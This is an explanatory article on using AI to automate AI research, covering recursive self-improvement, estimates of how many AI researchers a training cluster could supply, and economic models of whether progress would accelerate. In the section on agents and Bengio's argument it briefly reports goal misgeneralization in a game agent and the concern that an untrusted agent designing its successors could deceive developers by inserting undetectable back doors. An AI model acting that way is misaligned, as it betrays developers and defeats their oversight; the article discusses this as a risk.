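# Using AI to speed up AI research: how the research workforce could multiply, and the risks if the AI cannot be trusted

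## What it means for AI to do AI research

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of artificial intelligence research and development. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use their own models to help make the next ones. According to the *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI systems write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

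AI speeds up work in many sciences, such as chemistry, but AI research is a special case because its products include better AI researchers, which can immediately be used for more AI research.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

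### The work of AI research

Suppose a team at an AI company wants a model that is better at mathematics without paying more to train it. The team has chosen this question from dozens it might have picked. One idea is that the order of the training material might matter, and that easy problems should come before hard ones. Somebody writes code that sorts the material and trains two small models that differ only in the order of what they are trained on. The code runs for hours or days on expensive chips, and somebody monitors it in case it crashes.

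The new ordering scores two points higher, and the team has to judge the result. The gain may be luck, since every training run starts from random numbers. Some of the test problems may have slipped into the training material. The effect may also be real in a small model but vanish in one a hundred times larger. The team then decides whether to drop the idea or repeat the test at a larger scale, on chips that another team also wants.

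People in the field call the computing power those chips provide "compute." Companies use it to train models, run finished models for customers and do experiments like this one, and an hour of chip time used for one purpose is unavailable for the others. Most of the chips are GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes work on algorithms, data collection, new tools for models to use and better hardware. The report divides the work between the two main jobs at frontier companies (those with the most advanced models). Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising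 results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. In the example above, sorting the material is engineering, while suspecting that the two points might be luck is science.

AI has advanced further in some parts of AI research than in others. Toner and colleagues named engineering, especially coding, as one of the areas where AI provided most value. In AISI's later description, people still make the final judgement of ideas and results. But there is no widely accepted breakdown of the work as a whole. One that the workshop report uses divides it into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work, but this comes from a single small qualitative study. A claim that AI does a given percentage of AI research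 is therefore unclear unless it states what the percentage measures. Such a figure is easy to calculate for lines of code but not for good choices of research question.

### Training a model and running it

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. *Understanding AI*, a plain-language introduction, gives the example of two open Llama models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts how a stretch of text continues, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this process an enormous number of times. Later stages of training use the same kind of adjustment to reward good answers and successfully completed tasks.

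When training ends, the numbers stop changing. Running the model (engineers call this inference) means loading the numbers onto chips, feeding in a question and computing the answer.

A finished model is, in practice, a file. Its owner can load the file onto a second set of chips, and the second copy immediately has every ability of the first. Nobody can copy a human researcher, whose skill comes from decades of schooling and practice. A company that wants another such researcher has to hire one or wait for a student to learn the job.

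Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, and a single running copy needs only a small fraction of them. A company that has just finished training therefore already has the hardware to run a great many copies. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, rest part of their case on exactly this: the computing resources that trained an AI can afterwards run many instances of it side by side. (Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI.)

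A workforce of AI copies differs from a human one in a few ways. The copies start out identical, so they share the same gaps in knowledge and the same bad habits. A running model can keep notes, but it doesn't learn on the job as a human researcher does, because its parameters stay fixed until its developers train it again. Each copy also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

### Assistance, whole projects and recursive self-improvement

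People use "AI doing AI research" to describe achievements of very different sizes, and they often cite evidence of a small one to support claims of a large one.

In the smallest role, assistance, a human researcher runs the project and hands pieces of it to AI. At the 2025 workshop, one successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. In both cases a person chose the task and knew what the result was for. Some participants in these debates see such help as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others, Toner and colleagues found, consider it comparable to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

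An AI does a whole research project when it takes a question, writes the code, runs the experiments, interprets the results and reports a finding. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists several systems that do everything from generating an idea to writing the paper.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) offers a scale from 0 to 5 for how much a research project still depends on people, with less human intervention at higher levels. At level 1, the system performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At level 2, it links several tasks and may suggest experiments, but people intervene repeatedly. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments by itself and learns from the results, but people fix the question and the range of experiments beforehand. The scale measures only how much people intervene, so a system can rank high on it and still produce poor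 science.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, in the full case without human help. It differs from a series of whole projects in that the gains make the AI better at research. If an AI finds a way to cut the cost of training by a tenth, that is useful and saves the company money, but the loop closes only if the work also makes the next model better at finding improvements. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, present systems mostly don't do this. They make training or running a model more efficient, but leave the research process that finds the efficiencies unchanged.

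*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that self-improvement can involve a whole organisation of AI systems, human staff, automated tests and data centres, although the word "self" suggests a single program rewriting its own code. For the process to form a loop, the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. Researchers also use the term for much simpler techniques. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, found it applied to models that revise their own answers before giving them, and to models that learn from text they have generated.

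The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it for any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help more. By that definition, it is under way at the leading companies, whose models help to build better models. AISI uses the term only for full automation, with no human intervention needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also uses the strict sense. It describes an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds: "We are not there yet". A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore be right or wrong, depending on which sense the writer meant.

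A working loop also need not speed up. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, notes that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Each round takes time and resources, and if every round is harder than the last, progress can hold steady or slow even while the loop continues. Experimental results so far are modest. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September survey that shares its main title with the July one, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. They found no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

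*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more sceptical still. It compares the project to biologists' attempts, over some seventy years, to make self-replicating life out of ordinary chemicals, which have produced many of the components but no living thing. The essay argues that improving parts of an AI under human direction is likewise a radically different achievement from setting up a process that sustains itself. This is a fair warning that having many of the components does not amount to having a self-sustaining process. But the comparison is weaker in another respect, because the biologists have to start a process from nothing, whereas AI research already runs with people in it, and AI can take over their tasks one at a time.

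### Agents, goals and misalignment

Most of the systems that now do this work are agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, which is its goal. A chess program is a simple agent that observes the board and chooses legal moves with the goal of winning. When an engineer tells a coding agent to speed up software, the agent's goal is a shorter running time. It reads the code, edits it, runs it, times it and tries again.

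Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues say it depends on how intelligent the system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and how much it can do in the world. Their example for the last factor is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but has no way to act. Internet access greatly expands what an AI can do.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This can happen because the developers asked for the wrong thing, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. It can also happen when they asked for the right thing. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, rewarding it for getting the coin and for nothing else. During training the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it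 and went to the end of the level. It had learned a different goal that matched the intended one throughout training, so the researchers could not have detected the difference from its training scores.

### Bengio's argument

Bengio made the case for concern in an October 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. The leading companies, he wrote, are trying to build AI that can advance AI research. Training an AI as capable as the top handful of researchers in a lab would take tens of thousands of GPUs, but once it existed, the company could run it in parallel as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. The advanced research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude. Progress could then speed up so much that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in a few months to a few years, a range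 that Bengio attributes to "some experts".

Bengio says there is no guarantee that this scenario will come about, and that research obstacles could delay even human-level AI by many years or decades. Others have since made the workforce claim with fewer caveats. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, predicted in February that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

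The argument depends on several assumptions, and each could be wrong independently of the others. The cost of running the copies might limit their number more than the argument assumes. Extra researchers, human or AI, might spend much of their time waiting for chips. An AI might match the best people at writing code but be much worse at choosing what to work on, in which case the hundreds of thousands of AI workers would be engineers who still need direction.

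In 2025 Bengio and colleagues added that people should not rely on an untrusted agent to design its successors. Such an agent might trick its developers into building something that serves its own goals, for instance by proposing code with back doors (hidden ways into a program) that they cannot detect. Bengio and colleagues suggested that an AI with no goals might help with the same work more safely, and they want to build such a system, which they call Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate how probable statements are, much as a weather model estimates the chance of rain without having any goal of making it rain, but it would be far more general. Human scientists would use it to find out whether it is possible to build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how.

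The case for these steps does not depend on AI research speeding up explosively. Even a company whose research speeds up only slightly has reason to care whether the system writing its next model's training code is honest. But the steps do require a change of direction, because the AI systems that now write code and run experiments inside AI companies are agents.

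## Calculating how many researchers one trained model could supply

Bengio gave no calculation for his figure of hundreds of thousands of AI workers. A short calculation can estimate how much text the chips used to train a model could generate afterwards, by comparing the compute needed to train the model with the compute needed to run it. Converting that amount of text into a number of researchers is much harder.

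### From the training run to a headcount

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a dense model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

Training takes more operations per token than running the model. The model first predicts the next token, which takes the usual 2N operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about another 4N. That makes about 6N per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

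Suppose the company now uses the whole training cluster to run the finished model. In the time that training took, the cluster can do another 6ND operations. At 2N operations per token, it can generate:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so the size of the model does not affect the result. Many current models are not dense and activate only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counts two operations per active parameter. The number of active parameters also replaces N in the formula for training compute, so it still cancels out.

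Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. The training cluster could use that model to generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 900 billion a day. If an AI needs 1 million tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, the cluster could do the work of 900,000 researchers.

About 300,000 running copies would be enough to do the work of 900,000 researchers. A copy that generates 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's model, produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours, or three researcher-days of work. The 900,000 figure therefore already accounts for working fast and through the night, so multiplying it again for speed or long hours would count them twice.

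### How far the assumptions move the answer

The calculation assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens at once. When a model writes an answer, it produces tokens one after another, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again at each step. Their arithmetic units are often idle while they wait for this data. Companies reduce the idle time by processing hundreds of requests together, so the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. But the chips must also read a separate stored record of the text so far for each request.

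This is a particular problem for research agents, which work with long stretches of code, logs and earlier attempts. Epoch AI estimated how fast all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model. It calibrated its method on 111 measured runs of an earlier version of the model. For requests with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, they could generate only 500 million, a 40-fold drop. So a cluster could quite plausibly run agents at a tenth of the efficiency that the simple formula implies, which would leave 90,000 researchers in the illustration.

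The number of tokens in a day's work is even less certain. An AI may fail many times before it succeeds, and a company may assign several agents to the same problem and keep the best answer. If a researcher-day took 100 million tokens instead of 1 million, the cluster would supply 9,000 researchers at full efficiency. With both changes, it would supply 900, fewer than the leading companies already employ.

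Current spending on AI gives a rough idea of how many tokens one researcher could realistically use in a day. Epoch AI estimated from reports about Meta that the company's staff used about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. It also estimated that the $300 a day Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers would buy about 5 million. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth a day, and some use more than $7,000 worth. At the rate in the Apple estimate, $7,000 would buy more than 100 million output tokens, so 100 million a day for one researcher is no longer an absurd figure. These figures don't show how many tokens replace a day of human work, because all these people were directing AI rather than handing over their jobs, and someone who spends $7,000 may get several days' work for it.

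### Published estimates

Bengio's figure of "hundreds of thousands", from his 2024 Aspen Strategy Group paper, is about the same as the one in the first illustration. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a far higher figure of perhaps 100 million human-researcher equivalents by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published the same year.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) gives a more detailed estimate. It divides the number of tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the number of tokens in a human working day, and calculates each number in two ways.

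The number of tokens generated each day can be estimated from hardware or from use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for running models, and that they worked at 5–30% of their rated speed. That gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, depending on the size of GPT-5, then the company's main model. For use, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which suggests around 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 19 trillion.

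One way to estimate how many tokens equal a human working day is to convert thought into tokens. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. This assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought. The other method uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

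Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied the same approach to AI research. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day and a researcher-day at 500,000 tokens, which gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. Their central estimate is three times Epoch AI's, despite using about half as many tokens, because Epoch AI's central figures imply about 2.7 million tokens per working day.

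The weakest part of the estimate by Chan and colleagues is the figure of 500,000 tokens, which is the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research problems. A model can spend eight hours on a problem without achieving what an expert would in a day. The estimate also assumes that a future AI with an expert's skill will have the running costs of a present-day model. If expert-level work takes a larger model or much longer reasoning, the estimated number of researchers falls.

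Both estimates include chips that OpenAI needs to serve its customers. The company would have to shut down ChatGPT to put all 7 million or 20 million workers on its own research.

Some earlier estimates divided a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI notes that if a brain does 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips in 2025 amounted to only about 100,000 workers. That is one-seventieth of Epoch AI's central estimate, and nobody knows how many operations a second a brain actually does.

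Estimates for the whole world are larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory chip shipments to estimate how many AI processors manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents running at the same time on leading models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so the agents on leading models would match the weekly hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. This comparison doesn't account for how much an agent gets done in an hour, and most of these chips will be used for something other than AI research.

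Capacity is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), estimated that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured only by how many calculations chips can do per second, grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure uses an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit agents. In May, Epoch AI's model of a single fixed system had given slower growth of about 3.4-fold a year, so the rate depends on the method.

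Better software also raises the headcount, because it lets the same chips do more. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson found the cost of a given level of AI performance falling about 13-fold a year. Multiplying 13 by 4.6 would overstate the growth of the AI workforce, because part of the fall in cost comes from improvements in chips that the 4.6 figure already includes.

Actual use is far below what the hardware could support. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. If all of the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI counted at frontier companies in 2025 had each run 60 hours a day, the total would have been about 75,000 eight-hour working days per day, while estimates of what the hardware could support are in the millions. The gap may be closing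 fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

### Quality and duplicated effort

A headcount treats researchers as interchangeable. In the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same doubt applies to copies of a mediocre AI, since a million copies of a model that cannot recognise a promising research direction may not recognise one either.

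A headcount could also understate the value of a model's copies. Once the model is better than the best human researchers, its copies could be worth more than any number of ordinary researchers.

Even good researchers get in each other's way. Two teams may test the same idea without knowing it, or one team may finish a week after another has made its result pointless. Economists describe this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

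effective research labour = (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, 100 times as many researchers provide 100 times the effective labour. If λ is 0.5, they provide only 10 times as much, since 10 is the square root of 100. A company with 1,000 researchers that added the 900,000 from the illustration would have about 900 times its old workforce but only 30 times the effective labour.

The value of 0.5 for λ is only an example, and the evidence on the true value is poor. In Tadepalli's model, λ can be at most 1, but Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research and got 1.40. Taken literally, 1.40 means that researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way, and that 100 times as many researchers would do about 630 times as much research. That is hard to believe for such a large increase. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains attributed to software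 research in historical estimates may have come from growing compute. They add that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, which is much slower than a sudden 100-fold increase.

AI copies could waste either more or less effort than human researchers do. Identical copies that start from the same question will tend to think of the same ideas. But a company can give each copy a different idea to test and immediately share every result with all the others, which no human research community can do.

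### The work that stays slow

Some parts of a project may stay slow however many copies work on the rest. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the basic point about computers in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI could instantly do 90 days of the work in a 100-day project, the other 10 days would remain, so the project would be 10 times faster. That is the largest speed-up possible from accelerating those 90 days of work. If AI did that work only 10 times faster, it would take 9 days, the whole project would take 19 days, and the speed-up would be about 5 times. For a 100-fold speed-up, AI would have to do 99% of the work instantly.

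The parts of AI research that remain slow include human judgement about which results to trust and waiting for training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Extra researchers cannot get the result of a run before it finishes, but they can think about other things in the meantime, and they may find ways to make training more efficient or to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

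Research is more flexible than Amdahl's limit, which fixes how much of each kind of work a project needs. When AI takes over the coding, the people who used to write code can help judge results. Plentiful work can also replace some of the scarce kind. For example, a team with no expert to pick the best 5 of 50 ideas can test all 50.

Tadepalli puts this flexibility into a formula. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited capacity to do them, research output can rise at most by a factor of:

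(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With α at 90% and σ at zero, the formula gives 10, the same as Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, it gives about 370. The limit is therefore very sensitive to a number that nobody has measured well for AI research. Tadepalli's model also covers only the supply of thinking and leaves out the chips that experiments need, so a real company could hit a limit well before 370.

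### Shared blind spots and shared chips

Copies' shared weaknesses matter most when the copies check each other's work. If ten reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of missing an error, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If the ten are copies of one model, they may all miss the same errors, and the chance stays close to 20%. Real cases will fall in between, because a model's answers vary between attempts. A company can also mix models from different developers or keep people among the reviewers. Still, agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand scientists. Agents can also pick up bad habits from each other, including cheating.

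Finally, the calculation at the start assumed that the AI researchers could use the whole training cluster, but a real company has to divide its chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments.

The conflict with experiments is the most awkward, because AI researchers run on the same compute that their experiments need. Suppose that 1,000 human researchers have a whole cluster for their experiments, and the company then gives half of it to AI researchers and keeps the other half for experiments. At the rate in the illustration, this adds 450,000 AI researchers, so each researcher now has about one nine-hundredth as much compute for experiments as before. They could plan their experiments more carefully, get more out of each one or work on problems that need little compute. But the company can run only half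 as many experiments of the old size, and whether the extra thinking makes up for that depends on how far research labour can replace experimental compute.

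## Economic models of whether more research labour speeds up progress

A company that gained hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would probably make faster progress at first. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on how quickly the remaining improvements became harder to find and whether the new researchers had enough chips for their experiments. Most attempts to answer this question are based on a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995, with AI software replacing the technology of a whole economy.

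### The growth equation

The model describes the state of AI software with a single number, A. If this year's methods need half as much compute as last year's for the same result, A has doubled. It grows according to this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers (human or AI), and L^λ is effective research labour, which allows for duplicated effort. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A makes the equation easier to read:

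growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

More research labour raises the growth rate, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it. If β is above zero, meaning that improvements get harder to find, progress slows when the number of human researchers is fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required more and more researchers.

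Under full AI R&D automation, L no longer depends on how many people a company can hire. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, and it rises only if λ is larger than β.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI researchers that the next doubling takes less time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

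Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last, and the tenth takes 3.6 months. At r = 0.7, each takes about 16% more time, and the tenth takes almost two years. Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, take just under four years at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1 and almost eleven years at r = 0.7.

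With an r slightly above 1, progress looks much like it would with an r of exactly 1 for the first few years, with no sudden explosion. But if r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings would get so short that software would become infinitely good after about nine years, which is impossible. Computation has physical limits, so r must fall below 1 at some point, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

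### Estimating r from past research

If software efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies a simple way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input. Their central estimate was 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, the central estimate was also above 1, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues summarise the three central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9.

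Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these data are weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. The data on software efficiency are even more limited. They include only one average growth rate per subfield, so they don't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

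Computer chess has much better data, because chess programs have had ratings for decades. Tadepalli's table of published estimates gives r for chess as 0.83, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12, so the central estimate is below 1 in the field with the best data. Chess programs differ greatly from language models, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the higher figures.

The estimates for AI may also be too high, because some of the gains credited to software may come from growing compute. The Transformer, for example, improves performance much more at large scale than at small scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute stopped growing, which is what models of a software-only acceleration assume. Other errors bias the estimates downward. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they count a smarter AI researcher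 as worth only a proportionate number of ordinary ones.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without using papers. They calculated that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research input doubled about 1.7 times a year. Software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, and the ratio of the two rates gives an r of roughly 0.95. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, so it too is only a rough guide.

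Chan and colleagues used the estimates from the three subfields to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. They combined the average λ of 1.40 with the average β of 1.01, and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be more than ten times faster than at the start.

That result depends on λ as much as on r. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio stays the same, each doubling takes only 9% less time than the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 44 months instead of 17.

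### How much progress in a year

Even if r is below 1, AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a simulation to separate this jump from the acceleration that may follow. Davidson and Houlden work with Forethought, a research organisation that published an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson arguing that r could well be high enough for acceleration.

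The simulation begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. Three numbers determine the result, and Davidson and Houlden gave each a range:

- The initial jump makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Here r already includes an allowance for scarce experimental compute.
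- Software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits. As it gets closer, r falls towards zero.

The simulation ran many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than a year. In about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of all AI progress, about half of which came from growing compute. Since the simulation holds compute fixed, software has to advance by six years at its own recent pace to produce three years of total progress.

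Much of the projected progress comes from the initial jump in speed. If software progress became eight times faster and then stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall AI progress. But the figure of 8 is less well supported than the estimates of r, because it comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

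### When experiments are the limit

The basic equation treats research as pure thinking, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs like these in a formula called a production function. With equal weights on experimental compute (K) and research labour (L), it is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the combined research input, and it takes the place of L in the growth equation. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, applies to labour and compute instead of to different research tasks. Suppose both inputs start at 1, and a company then multiplies its research labour by 100 without adding chips for experiments. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Other values of σ give very different answers:

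| σ | F with 100 times the labour | F with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | about 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes. More labour always helps, because AI researchers with few chips can choose and design their experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however much labour is added. At σ = 0, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of computing, so extra researchers without extra chips add nothing.

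The ceiling on the speed of progress can still be high. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* assumes a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster than today. Progress could not keep accelerating for ever, but a company could make large advances before it got near that ceiling.

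At σ = 1, the case between substitutes and complements, there is no ceiling, but extra labour has less effect. Ho and Whitfill consider this case with a weight of two-thirds on compute, based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Doubling research labour then raises the combined input by only 26%, and r falls by two-thirds. Their estimates drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1. Davidson and Houlden also assume σ = 1, but their adjustments include an upward one for AI getting smarter, and their median estimate is 1.2.

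### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for frontier AI research. In their model, if σ is above 1, software progress can accelerate without more compute as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can accelerate indefinitely only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But if improvements did get easier to find, even a fixed group of human researchers would set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

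Their method estimates σ from how strongly the ratio of compute to staff responds to the ratio of wages to compute prices. If researchers' wages double while the price of compute stays the same, a company that can easily use compute in place of people will buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't will keep roughly the same mix and pay the higher wages.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

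Researchers at a frontier company may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which get bigger every year. The second version of the model therefore changes one assumption. It uses as an input the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. With the same data, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

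The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, a calculation became far cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The companies bought so many of the cheaper calculations that wages fell as a share of spending, which is how buyers behave when one input can substitute for another. Experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so fast. Measured in experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising, as buyers do when they can't easily replace it.

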